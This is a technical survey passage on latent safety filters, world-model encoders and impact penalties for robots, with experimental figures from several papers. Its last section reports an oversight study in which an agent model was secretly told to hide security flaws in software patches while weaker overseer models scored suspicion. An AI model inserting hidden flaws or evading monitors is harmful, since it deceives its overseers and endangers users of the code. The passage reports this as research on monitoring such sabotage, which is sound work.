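Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the usual construction. A classifier gives each code z a score ℓ(z), which is positive for safe codes and negative for unsafe ones. The filter then learns a value V(z) by practising inside the world model:

V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

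Here z′ is the code that the world model predicts after action *a*, and γ is just below 1. Because of the minimum, V is close to the lowest score along the best available course of action. If the scores along that course are 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6, V at the start is close to −0.2. In an AUP Q-value, later gains could offset the low score.

When a proposed action leads to a code with a low V, the filter switches to a fallback policy, which always picks the action with the highest predicted V. The filter therefore needs the world model's code to show how close the robot is to harm, and its predictions to show which actions lead away from harm.

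### Wax on a hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested both requirements on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025, revised October 2026). In the first task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. A colour camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature, while an infrared camera shows the heat directly.

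The team trained Dreamer world models on 180 recorded trajectories. One received only colour images, and another received colour and infrared. The robot's basic policy held the pan still, so only the filter could save the wax. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter left it on the plate 17 times.

The 85% figure measures failures to lift, not confirmed overheating. A trial also ended when the model's classifier labelled the wax as failed, and the colour-only classifier could be wrong. The colour-only filter sometimes intervened while the wax was still fairly cool and sometimes when it was already too hot. The infrared filter usually intervened just before the wax reached the failure threshold.

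The colour-only model's main error was an excess of false alarms. Kim and colleagues had each model predict 16 steps ahead without further images and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones:

| | Colour only | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcomes that the model predicted as safe | 18% | 20% |
| Safe outcomes that the model predicted as unsafe | 17% | 0.4% |

Both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe outcomes (calculated from the reported shares of all outcomes), but the colour-only model also predicted failure in many cases that ended safely. In one example, it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in failure. If the model rates lifting as dangerous as staying still, the fallback policy has no basis for choosing to lift.

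A simulated version of the task shows another way the fallback can fail. A vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot region, but the colour image shows the burn only after the vehicle leaves. The filter with infrared steered the vehicle out before it overheated, whereas the colour-only filter stopped it inside the region, where the burn stayed hidden. A penalty based on colour images could also encourage an agent to keep damage out of sight, because hidden damage doesn't change the code.

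The features in the wax task were also trained on safety labels, which an impact penalty's features would not be. Kim and colleagues used the classifier's errors to update the whole world model, including the encoder. The colour-only code was still inadequate, which suggests the problem was more the camera than a lack of guidance in training.

AUP would have trouble with this task even with perfect temperature readings, because the wax overheats when the robot does nothing, and AUP never penalizes the no-op. The experiment provides evidence about whether features can represent heat, but a penalty would also need a baseline that counts neglect as damage.

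### Measuring what the camera reveals

Before using the filters, Kim and colleagues measured how much each kind of observation reveals about safety. Let Y be the label, safe or unsafe, and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and the mutual information I(Y; X) is the average amount by which the observation reduces it. Their measure is the ratio

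I(Y; X) / H(Y)

which is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it settles the matter. Nobody can compute this exactly for images, but a classifier that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound. Its average log loss is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains after seeing X, so subtracting the loss from H(Y) can't overstate the information.

The score was 0.221 for the colour images and 0.801 for the infrared images. The high infrared score is unsurprising because the team based the failure threshold on infrared brightness. But a classifier using the colour images was right 87.0% of the time, which looks good.

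Accuracy is misleading here because most moments are safe. About 90% of the outcomes in the 16-step prediction test were safe. On data with that balance, a classifier could ignore the image, always give a 10% chance of failure and be right 90% of the time whenever its answer is taken as "safe". The entropy of such a label is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the classifier's log loss is also 0.47 bits, so its information score is 0. The same accuracy problem appeared in the simulated task, where the colour classifier was right 86.4% of the time but averaged only 73.8% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. With infrared, these figures were 98.2% and 96.6%.

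A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better classifier might find more of it. The test also uses single observations, while a world model can draw on earlier ones. Ten minutes of colour video showing the pan on the plate would be indirect evidence that the wax is hot. The wax filter's training included little such evidence, since each training run began from five observations at three per second, or less than two seconds of history.

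The test could be an easy first check for an impact penalty. A designer could label a few hundred examples of known harms and measure how much information the code contains about each harm. The test can't cover harms that nobody has thought to label.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. The camera can't show which, but a touch sensor in the gripper provides evidence. Unlike the wax, spilled rice is visible afterwards. Kim and colleagues call the rice problem a prediction gap, because the model can recognise a spill but can't predict it. They call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the colour image doesn't show the current danger.

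In the rice model, a large pretrained image encoder called DINOv3 produced the codes, and a separate classifier estimated the probability of a spill. Averaged over the 16-step prediction test, the colour-only model scored almost as well as the one with touch, with F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991. F1 falls when a model misses safe outcomes or wrongly predicts safety. The two models disagreed on only about 1% of the outcomes, so the average barely reflects the cases where touch matters.

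The robot then tilted a full bottle 50 times. For more than half of the action sequences that led to spills, the colour-only model predicted a failure probability below 0.2. It could not distinguish them from the same movements with an empty bottle.

The team's remedy was to lower the threshold for intervention, using a method called conformal calibration. They wanted to accept at most 12% of the actions that cause spills. With 50 recorded spills, this meant setting the threshold at the sixth-lowest failure probability in the set. The result was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the latter had to reject any action with even a 2% predicted chance of a spill. In 50 new trials with each kind of bottle, the filters allowed the pouring motion this often:

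| Bottle | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

The two filters were equally safe with full bottles. But the colour-only filter also blocked most harmless pours, because it couldn't tell the bottles apart.

Similarly, if a full and an empty bottle have the same code, raising λ in an impact penalty would increase the penalty for tilting either one without distinguishing between them. The designer also loses a safeguard that Kim and colleagues had, because they needed 50 labelled spills to set their threshold.

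### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model, which received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. The infrared camera was therefore needed for training but not on the working robot.

The extra training could not add information to a colour image, and the encoder's information score was only 0.15. But the training did improve the model's predictions of outcomes 16 steps ahead, with an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the ordinary colour-only model and 0.986 for the model that received infrared. Using the model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

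Its timing remained poor, and it stepped in earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. Most likely, the model had learned that lifting a pan cools it, which is true at any temperature, but still couldn't tell how hot a particular pan was. Kim and colleagues caution that their experiments can't separate the benefit of a better code from that of better predictions.

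This approach could suit an impact penalty, because an infrared image is neither a task reward nor a label of harm. A designer could fit a training robot with many sensors, train the encoder to reconstruct all of their readings, and leave most of the sensors off the final product. The wax experiment doesn't isolate this effect, since safety labels also shaped the third model. The designer also has to choose the sensors, and needs some idea that heat matters to choose an infrared camera.

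### States that share a code

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a simple limit on any filter of this kind. Let x be the true state of the world, g(x) the observation it produces and E the encoder. The code is then

Φ(x) = E(g(x))

and the filter's decision on an action u is some function r(Φ(x), u). If two states x and x′ have the same code, then r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u) for every action. Suppose that u is safe in x and harmful in x′. The filter must either accept it in both states or refuse it in both, so it is wrong at least once. More training for the classifier doesn't help, because the classifier has nothing else to go on.

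Likewise, a penalty computed only from the code and the action is the same for any two states that share a code, even if their futures differ. This is stronger in one way than the earlier bisimulation result, where the whole and the broken vase also led to the same future codes. Here the futures may diverge, but a Q-network that receives only the current code can at best learn the average Q-value across them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action lowers an auxiliary Q-value by 0.7 when an obstacle is in the way and has no effect otherwise. If the obstacle is there one time in seven, a well-trained network gives a drop of 0.1 in both cases.

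A second part of the proof covers why the two states share a code. If g(x) = g(x′), the robot's sensors produce the same observation in both states, so every encoder must give them the same code. If the observations differ but the codes match, the encoder has dropped the difference, and another encoder could keep it. The bottle fits the first case when the robot has only a camera.

An earlier paper, *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), shows how hard it can be to notice a dropped variable. Its example is a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. The code keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Two runs can produce identical codes and actions even though one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. The model can predict the codes perfectly, so checking its prediction error does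 not reveal that anything is missing.

They then trained 30 pairs of small encoders. The only difference within each pair was that one encoder had an extra loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the code. This cut the typical error in reading the position from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm. The largest measured error in the model's predictions was, if anything, higher for the encoders with the extra loss (1.29 against 0.96 on average). A designer who picked the world model with the lowest prediction error might therefore have picked the worse encoder for safety. The extra loss worked because the designers knew that the cart's position mattered and could measure it.

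Training on task reward can also cause a model to lose information, as with the vase. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action.

### Counting the overlap

A neural network gives nearly every image a slightly different code, so exact matches between codes almost never occur in recorded data. In their November paper, Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar codes and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a harmful one.

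Suppose a recording contains 16 safe transitions and 4 harmful ones, which fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Cells B and C both contain harmful transitions, so the overlap is (5 + 3) / 16, or 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject all four harmful transitions only by rejecting both cells, which also rejects half of the safe transitions. A better encoder might move B's single harmful transition into C, which would reduce the overlap to 3/16, or about 19%.

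The overlap depends on cell size. With very large cells, almost every cell contains some harm, and with very small ones, most cells contain a single transition and the overlap approaches zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders only at the same resolution. A single harmful transition also counts against every safe one in its cell, but a real filter can separate transitions within a cell, so the overlap doesn't predict how many safe actions the filter will block.

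### A block in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three encoders in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and a block sits in a random place in each episode. The block appears in the images but not in the readings of the ball's position and velocity. An action counts as harmful if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while it brakes afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

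The first encoder belonged to the planner's world model, which learned without safety labels by predicting the next code and inferring each action from the codes before and after it. The second belonged to a similar model that also learned to predict the labels. The third was a separate network trained on the labels alone, and the planner didn't use it. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of harmful actions.

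| | Planner's encoder | Encoder with labels added | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Harmful actions involving the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder's filter cut these to 6% and 1%. With the other two filters, at most 1% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, largely because these filters stopped the planner so often.

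To check whether the codes represented the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in its position. The proposed action was harmful in one scene of each pair and safe in the other. With the planner's encoder, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The typical distance between that encoder's codes for the two scenes in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between codes from different pairs. The separate encoder's filter made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

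This is direct evidence that an encoder trained without task reward can fail to represent a visible hazard, probably because predicting the next code doesn't require the code to contain the block. This kind of training can even omit a system's unstable dynamics. The result doesn't directly apply to SafeLife's autoencoder, because Mootz and colleagues didn't test a model that reconstructs images.

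The planner's filter accepted only about 2% of all harmful actions, as intended, but it accepted 15% of those in which the block caused the harm. The average was low because collisions with walls were common and the filter could recognise them from the ball's position and speed. SafeLife's averages could hide a similar difference.

Adding labels to the world model helped surprisingly little. The separate encoder was also a convolutional network instead of a vision transformer, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The first two encoders came from one training run each, and all the results come from a single maze. In the test on recorded data, a filter given the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions, more than the separate encoder's 16%. That filter had all the relevant information, so its classifier must have used the information less well. A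 poor result from one classifier is therefore weak evidence that a code lacks something, although the nearly identical codes in the scene pairs leave little doubt that information about the block is missing.

The third design somewhat supports using separate encoders for acting and for safety. But it kept the block in its representation because the labels penalized leaving it out. A separate encoder for an impact penalty would have to represent such objects without those labels.

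### Which failures a better encoder could repair

The remedy depends on where the information was lost:

| Harm | Where the information was lost | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Ball hits the block | The image shows the block, but the planner's encoder drops it | A different encoder |
| Cart leaves the track | The input includes the cart's position, but the code keeps it poorly or not at all | A training loss that preserves it |
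| Wax overheats | The colour image reveals little about the temperature | An infrared camera |
| Full bottle spills | The camera can't see inside the bottle | A touch sensor |

To tell whether a failure comes from the encoder or the observations, designers can train one classifier on the raw observations and another on the encoder's codes, using the same labels. If only the first classifier succeeds, the encoder is probably discarding the information. If both fail, the robot probably needs another sensor or a longer memory.

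Memory can help when information missing from the present observation appeared in earlier ones. When the robot kicks the credit card under the fridge, the card leaves the camera's view, but earlier images showed it on the floor. An encoder that combines past and present images could keep a record that the card is under the fridge. Memory would not help with a bottle that was filled before the robot first saw it, unless the robot had some other clue to its contents.

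A world model can also fail because of gaps in its training data. Seo and colleagues trained one on images of a car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model had to predict the car driving into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The camera could see the area, but the recordings had no example of the car inside it, and a different encoder would not have changed that. To address this, the researchers trained several prediction networks and treated strong disagreement between them as a sign of danger. This can keep a robot away from unfamiliar situations without harm labels, but it gives no warning about familiar actions whose damage the sensors never register.

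## Larger and newer self-supervised encoders

A larger encoder might fix a code that omits a visible block, but "larger" can mean several things. The code can have more numbers, which gives it room for more detail. The network that computes the code can have more parameters and so make finer distinctions. The training data can cover more kinds of scene, which makes it more likely to include something like a vase. The robot can also carry more sensors, and only this change could reveal the heat of the wax or the rice in the bottle. The SafeLife sweep enlarged the code but did not test a larger network.

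These changes don't affect what information the training loss encourages an encoder to keep. Reconstruction and next-code prediction are two common losses, and encoders trained with them miss different information.

### What reconstruction keeps

A typical reconstruction loss for an image with D pixels is

(1/D) × Σ_d (x_d − x̂_d)²

where x_d is the true brightness of a pixel and x̂_d is the decoder's version. Take a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, with brightness from 0 to 1. A small vase at the back of the room breaks, and 50 pixels change by 0.3 each. A decoder that still draws the whole vase adds 50 × 0.3² / 50,176 ≈ 0.00009 to the loss. A decoder that gets the brightness of the entire room wrong by 0.02 adds 0.0004, more than four times as much.

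Damage counts for even less when it is rare. The simplest autoencoder, a linear one, keeps the patterns of variation that account for the most squared error over the training set. If the vase is broken in 1% of the images, the breakage accounts for a squared error of 0.01 × 0.99 × 50 × 0.3² ≈ 0.045 per image, summed over pixels. Room brightness with a standard deviation of 0.02 accounts for about 20, or 450 times as much. The code includes the breakage only if it has room left after every pattern with a larger total.

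A larger code helps because encoding more detail lowers the reconstruction error until the image is reproduced perfectly. Once the code has captured the light, the furniture and the robot's arm, the remaining detail includes the vase. But it also includes the folds of a curtain and camera noise, so a penalty computed from the code would have to handle those as well.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared reconstruction with two alternatives in a common version of Dreamer. The agents explored without task reward, each guided by one of 24 signals such as surprise or novelty. Policies for specific tasks were then trained inside the finished world models. Reconstruction was generally the best choice for tasks controlled from images. On Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best combination reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on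 the task. The three kinds of model also differed in other training details, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The results still suggest that reconstruction keeps information useful for tasks nobody specified in advance, but they don't show whether it keeps information that no task uses.

### What next-code prediction keeps

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has no decoder. It learns to predict the code of the next observation from the present code and the action. One recent version minimizes

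|P(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}|² + w × SIGReg(Z)

where P is the predictor, z_t is the code at time t, a_t is the action and w is a weight. The first part alone would be zero if every image had the same code, a failure known as collapse. SIGReg prevents this by looking at a batch of codes Z along many random directions and penalizing any departure from a standard bell curve.

An object's size on screen has no direct effect on this loss, because SIGReg pushes every direction in the code towards the same spread. The loss depends instead on how predictable each feature is. If a feature has a spread of 1 and a correlation of ρ with its own previous value, the best linear forecast from that value has an average squared error of 1 − ρ². This error is 0.99 for a flickering lamp with a correlation of 0.1, and about 0.02 for slowly changing daylight with a correlation of 0.99. A vase is also easy to predict,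 since it usually stays whole or stays broken. But the loss doesn't penalize leaving the vase out, and encoding daylight in its place would satisfy the loss just as well.

### A perfect score with essential information missing

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that this loss can reach its minimum while the code omits something the agent needs. They study unstable modes, motions in which a small deviation keeps growing unless a controller corrects it. One example is the tipping of a pole balanced on a cart. A controller that receives only the code can't keep the pole upright unless the code reveals the tipping.

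Their proof constructs an encoder that drops every unstable mode. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the state has two parts, u and s, and an action a affects both:

u′ = 1.2 × u + a

s′ = 0.5 × s + a

Without any action, s decays and u grows. If the encoder outputs only s, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predictor can forecast the next code with no error, because s′ depends only on s and a. If s is also normally distributed in the training data, this encoder minimizes SIGReg too. But the code omits u, so a deviation of 0.01 in u grows to about 2.4 in 30 steps (0.01 × 1.2³⁰) without changing the code.

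A larger network would not help, because the loss is already as low as it can be. A code with two numbers would help in this linear example, because SIGReg would require them to vary independently, so the encoder would have to include u. But with camera images, a nonlinear encoder has plenty of other detail to fill a larger code.

The team's remedy is an inverse-dynamics loss. A second network receives the codes at the start and end of H steps and has to recover the H actions in between:

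(1/H) × Σₖ |âₖ − aₖ|²

Here âₖ is the recovered version of action aₖ. In the example with H = 2, taking the actions 1 and then 0 changes s by the same amount as taking 0 and then 0.5. The network needs u to tell the two sequences apart, because u changes by 1.2 in one case and 0.5 in the other. Toso and colleagues prove for linear systems in general that the encoder cannot discard any direction of change that actions can produce within H steps, provided the training actions are varied enough and the network recovers them exactly.

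They tested the remedy in simulation, with ten trials per task. On the cart and pole, a standard linear controller succeeded in every trial with codes trained by prediction and action recovery, and in none with codes trained by prediction and SIGReg. Planners moved a two-legged walker an average of 0.06 m and 0.66 m with two versions of the SIGReg codes, 9.15 m with action recovery, and 14.43 m with the true dynamics. But the linear controller's failures on the cart and pole overstate how much information the SIGReg codes lost. Two other planners, which search over sequences of actions, balanced the pole in 90–100% of trials with the SIGReg codes, so those codes must have retained some information about the pole's tipping.

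Training an encoder to recover actions preserves information about a vase only if the vase helps identify the actions. With H = 1 in the example, the change in s is enough to recover the action, so the encoder can discard u. The final position of a robot's arm may likewise show how the arm moved, whether or not a vase was in the way. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the planner's encoder had also learned to infer actions, but it still discarded information about the block.

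### Features for what the agent can influence

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, derive features from empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent learns a set of skills, each of which is a policy, and a network called a discriminator guesses which skill the agent used. If K is the skill, s₀ the starting state and S⁺ a later state, empowerment is the largest attainable value of

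I(K; S⁺ | s₀)

the information that the later state gives about the skill. An agent that can choose reliably among four distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of 2 bits.

The discriminator uses one encoder for the starting state and another for the later state. Each keeps only what helps to identify the skill. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the features exclude anything that actions cannot affect and that does not change the effects of actions, such as passing clouds. They tested this by adding random noise to the observations in a maze, a four-legged robot task and a simulated kitchen. The features were at least about 1,000 times as sensitive to the real state as to the noise.

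Maximizing empowerment looks well suited to learning features that detect side effects. An agent influences the damage it causes, so the features should keep that damage and drop background changes that would trigger a penalty at random. The argument holds in a simple case. Suppose a robot can end up in any of four places and can choose to break or spare a vase on the way. A code that includes the vase distinguishes eight outcomes, or 3 bits, while a code without it distinguishes only four, or 2 bits. Maximizing empowerment therefore favours including the vase even if no task reward depends on it, whereas training on task reward gives no incentive to include it.

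The argument fails for accidents. Suppose the vase falls over half the time when the robot walks past, whatever else the robot does. A whole vase and a broken one are then equally good evidence that the robot walked past, so the vase's condition doesn't help identify the robot's skill. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the later-state encoder gives two states the same code if every policy reaches them in the same proportion. Their example is a door that is locked or open by chance. The starting-state encoder does separate those two cases, because an open door gives the agent more options. But that encoder ignores the colour of a wall, and the vase or its pieces are similar if the robot can no longer affect them. These features represent control, so they can miss damage that the robot caused but did not control.

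The guarantee that the features keep everything the agent can control holds only under strict conditions. The controllable part of the world must be deterministic, and for any two of its states there must be a starting state from which the agent can reach either one in exactly n steps. Bastankhah and colleagues also prove that without such conditions, the two encoders together can miss something controllable.

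The number of skills also limits what the encoder learns. With 16 skills, the later state can give at most 4 bits of information about which one the agent used. If the robot's position already identifies the skill, the encoder gains nothing by including the vase. More skills would help, but the agent would then learn about breakage by breaking things on purpose, since broken objects add to the outcomes it can produce. This training would have to happen in a simulator or among objects that nobody minds losing.

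Bastankhah and colleagues did not test whether their features register damage. Keller and colleagues found that exploration driven by empowerment and similar goals did badly when agents learned from images, possibly because information is hard to estimate from so many pixels. This result is about the experience the agents collected, because their world models learned their codes with other losses, but it suggests that the method may also do badly with camera images.

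### DINO-WM and LeWorldModel

Two recent world models differ in how much pretraining they use. DINO-WM uses a frozen copy of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and trains only a predictor for the codes. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a small encoder and a predictor together from recorded images and actions, using the loss with SIGReg given earlier. Neither model needs task reward. To plan, both search for actions whose predicted final code is close to the code of a goal image.

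*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block and another in which a robot arm moves a cube. The last row of the table, taken from the LeWorldModel paper, gives the correlation between the block's true angle and the angle computed from the code with a simple linear formula.

| | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
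| Encoder's training images | 142 million varied images | recordings of the task's environment |
| Code for one image | a separate code for each of about 200 patches | one code of 192 numbers |
| Success at pushing the block | 92% | 94% |
| Success at moving the cube | 86% | 72% |
| Linear reading of the block's angle | 0.979 | 0.902 |

The larger pretrained encoder did better on the cube and made the block's angle easier to read. A small neural network could read the angle almost equally well from either code (0.995 and 0.990), so the LeWorldModel code contained most of the information in a form that was harder to extract. Because the encoder, its training data and the size of the code all differ in this comparison, it can't show which of them helped. Enlarging LeWorldModel's code improved planning only up to a certain size.

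All of these measurements concern objects that the agent moves to complete its task. Maes and colleagues tested something closer to incidental change. They measured surprise, the gap between the predicted and actual outcomes, in recordings where an object suddenly either jumped to a random place or changed colour. The jumps raised surprise significantly in all three environments, but the colour changes had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Damage such as a scorched table or trampled grass is more like a colour change than a jump.

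The code may still include colour despite that result. In a separate test, recolouring the background cut LeWorldModel's success rate on the block-pushing task from 50.8% to 6%, so the change must have disturbed the code or the predictions. DINO-WM's success rate fell from 20% to 10%. A code can therefore respond strongly to a harmless change of background and weakly to a change in one object, which is roughly the opposite of what an impact penalty needs.

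DINO-WM encodes each image patch separately, which offers some protection because a small object can dominate its own patch. But an auxiliary goal has to combine the patches into one reward. Suppose the goal adds up one number from each of 200 patches, these numbers vary independently, and breaking a vase changes one of them by one standard deviation. The sum then shifts by 1/√200, or about 7%, of its own standard deviation. By the earlier SafeLife calculation, a permanent shift of that size would justify a short detour if the Q-values were accurate. If a cloud changes all the patches together, the sum varies much more, and the vase's effect is smaller relative to that variation. Breaking the vase would have a larger relative effect if several goals each covered a small region, but each goal would need its own Q-values.

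### What changes as encoders and data grow

A direct test of scale would use one training method, vary only the size of the encoder or its training set, and measure how much the encoder's output changes when one small object in a scene breaks. Evidence from related tasks is less direct and mixed.

Some evidence clearly favours larger and newer encoders. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) includes scores for estimating the distance to each point in indoor scenes with two sizes of DINOv2, both trained on the same 142 million images. The small encoder placed 84.8% of points within the accepted margin, and the next size up placed 87.8%. *DINOv3* (2025) presents the successor to DINOv2. On a benchmark that requires labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, one DINOv3 encoder beat DINOv2, the best competitor of similar size, by more than 6 points. Another performed almost as well as its teacher,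 a model with nearly ten times as many parameters. A designer may therefore get most of the benefit of a huge encoder from a much smaller one.

Small objects are a harder test. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) compares object detectors built on DINOv3 with predecessors of similar size. It scores them by average precision on a standard set of photographs, where higher is better.

| Object size | Earlier small detector | Small detector with DINOv3 | Largest detector with DINOv3 |
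|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 31 | about 31 | 39.2 |
| Medium | 52.6 | 55.3 | 62.8 |
| Large | 65.7 | 70.3 | 75.9 |

Switching to DINOv3 improved detection of medium and large objects but left the small-object score almost unchanged. The paper concludes that DINOv3 has only a limited ability to represent fine detail. The largest detector did much better on small objects than the small one. But its predecessor of the same size was already about as good, so the improvement came from the detector's size, not from newer pretrained features. All of these detectors also learned from labelled objects, while an impact penalty would have no labels identifying which small things matter.

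Pretraining on varied data helps in some cases. In *WoMAP* (2025), a world model for finding objects that a user names, a frozen DINOv2 encoder worked better than one trained from scratch on the model's own recordings. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on those recordings made training unstable and performance worse. But in the maze task of Toso and colleagues, a planner using DINOv2 codes reached the goal in only 5 of 10 trials. It succeeded in all 10 with codes from iBOT, another pretrained encoder, and in 9 or 10 with most of the encoders trained from scratch. Ten trials are too few for a firm ranking, but broad pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that the code will suit a particular environment.

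*RoboJEPA* (2026) first trained its predictors on codes from V-JEPA 2, an encoder pretrained on video. Predictors above a certain size often collapsed, and adding data often made training unstable. The researchers suspect that the codes lacked good local detail. The encoder's successor, V-JEPA 2.1, classifies images and videos about as well but is much better at estimating depth and outlining objects. The researchers therefore consider local detail the most important property for scaling up a robot's world model. This remains a hypothesis, because the two encoders also differ in size and training.

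More sensors do not automatically help either. Keller and colleagues found that the best type of world model depended on whether the agent received images or readings from its own joints. But adding past observations can greatly reduce prediction error. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, simulated a rotating point and gave a model only one of its two coordinates. The model's error in predicting 16 steps ahead was 0.778 with the current reading alone and 0.056 with the last eight readings. Several readings together show which way the point is moving, which even a larger encoder could not determine from a single reading.

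### From a good code to a good forecast

AUP relies on Q-values, which depend on what happens after an action, so an encoder that registers damage isn't enough. *DUET-DINO* (2026) examines encoding and prediction separately in a robot-arm task. As the arm moved, the DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 codes changed by similar amounts between frames. But with images from the robot's wrist camera, the predictor trained on V-JEPA 2 codes underestimated the changes. A penalty based on its predictions would tend to be too small, even though the encoder had registered the change.

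Forecasts also become less certain further into the future. In another simulation by Wang and colleagues, a quantity kept 90% of its value at each step and received fresh random noise. Their model learned the 90% almost exactly, but its squared error still rose from 0.998 after one step to 5.10 after 16 because the noise accumulated. To estimate a penalty from simulated futures, a designer would have to average many of them, or use the same random draws for the action and the no-op so that most of the noise cancels.

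They also prove that, in a linear model, a penalty against collapse can affect the predictor only by changing the codes. For a given set of codes, it does not favour a predictor that stays accurate for longer. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 barely changed the error over eight steps.

None of these studies computes an attainable-utility penalty from a pretrained world model. They measure planning, forecasting or how accurately known quantities can be read from a code, and none penalizes agents for side effects. It is therefore still unknown whether AUP would protect a vase better with DINO-WM's codes than with the single number used in SafeLife.

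### Language-model scores in place of Q-values

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, bring AUP's formula to language-model agents by removing the Q-values. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. A panel of overseers also scores every action, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

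where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. An overseer can be anything that outputs a number. In the two main experiments, each was a call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model weaker than the agent it judged.

The system also adjusts λ as it goes. After each action it observes a loss ℓ, for example 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and updates

λ ← λ + η × (ℓ − α)

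Here α is the rate of harm the designer accepts, and η is a step size. One harmful action raises λ sharply, and a run of harmless ones gradually lowers it.

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, with a different amount of work allowed for each patch. With probability one half, it was given a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in the patch that received the most work. The default was the patch that received the least work. Ten overseers read each patch along with a few random files from the project and scored how suspicious the patch looked.

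| | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Accepted rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accepted rate of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

This tests a harm that the task leaves out. Each project's tests measured whether a patch fixed the issue, and the flawed patches were meant to pass them. The overseers didn't know which kinds of flaw to expect. But the system learned after every choice whether the patch was flawed and used this to set λ, so someone had to be able to recognise the harm, at least afterwards. If nobody noticed a broken vase, ℓ would be 0 and λ would fall.

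The second experiment used text adventures in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Each of five overseers checked for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty, and the default was the option with the fewest violations. With an accepted rate of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game, while the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The game's reward doesn't include these harms, but the designers had specified them for the overseers.

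Neither experiment tests features learned purely by reconstruction or prediction. Developers also train chat models such as Haiku to follow instructions and to respond in ways people approve of, so Haiku's judgement of what looks suspicious draws on human preferences. This may help in practice, because a language model may know that people value vases without having trained in the room where the vase stands. But it can apply that knowledge only to damage that appears in the description it receives.

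Overman and Bayati show how strongly the method depends on the overseers' ability to tell actions apart. Suppose a flawed patch has a utility 0.92 higher than the default, roughly the largest gap possible in the software experiment. If ten overseers each change their score by 0.3, the penalty before multiplication by λ is 3, and a λ of about 0.31 is enough to reject the patch. If their changes add up to only 0.1, λ must reach 9.2. It takes time to rise that far, and harmful actions continue in the meantime. With the experiment's step size of 0.3 and 300 issues, the guarantee allows the overall rate of harm to exceed the accepted rate by about 0.7 percentage points in the first case and about 10.5 in the second.

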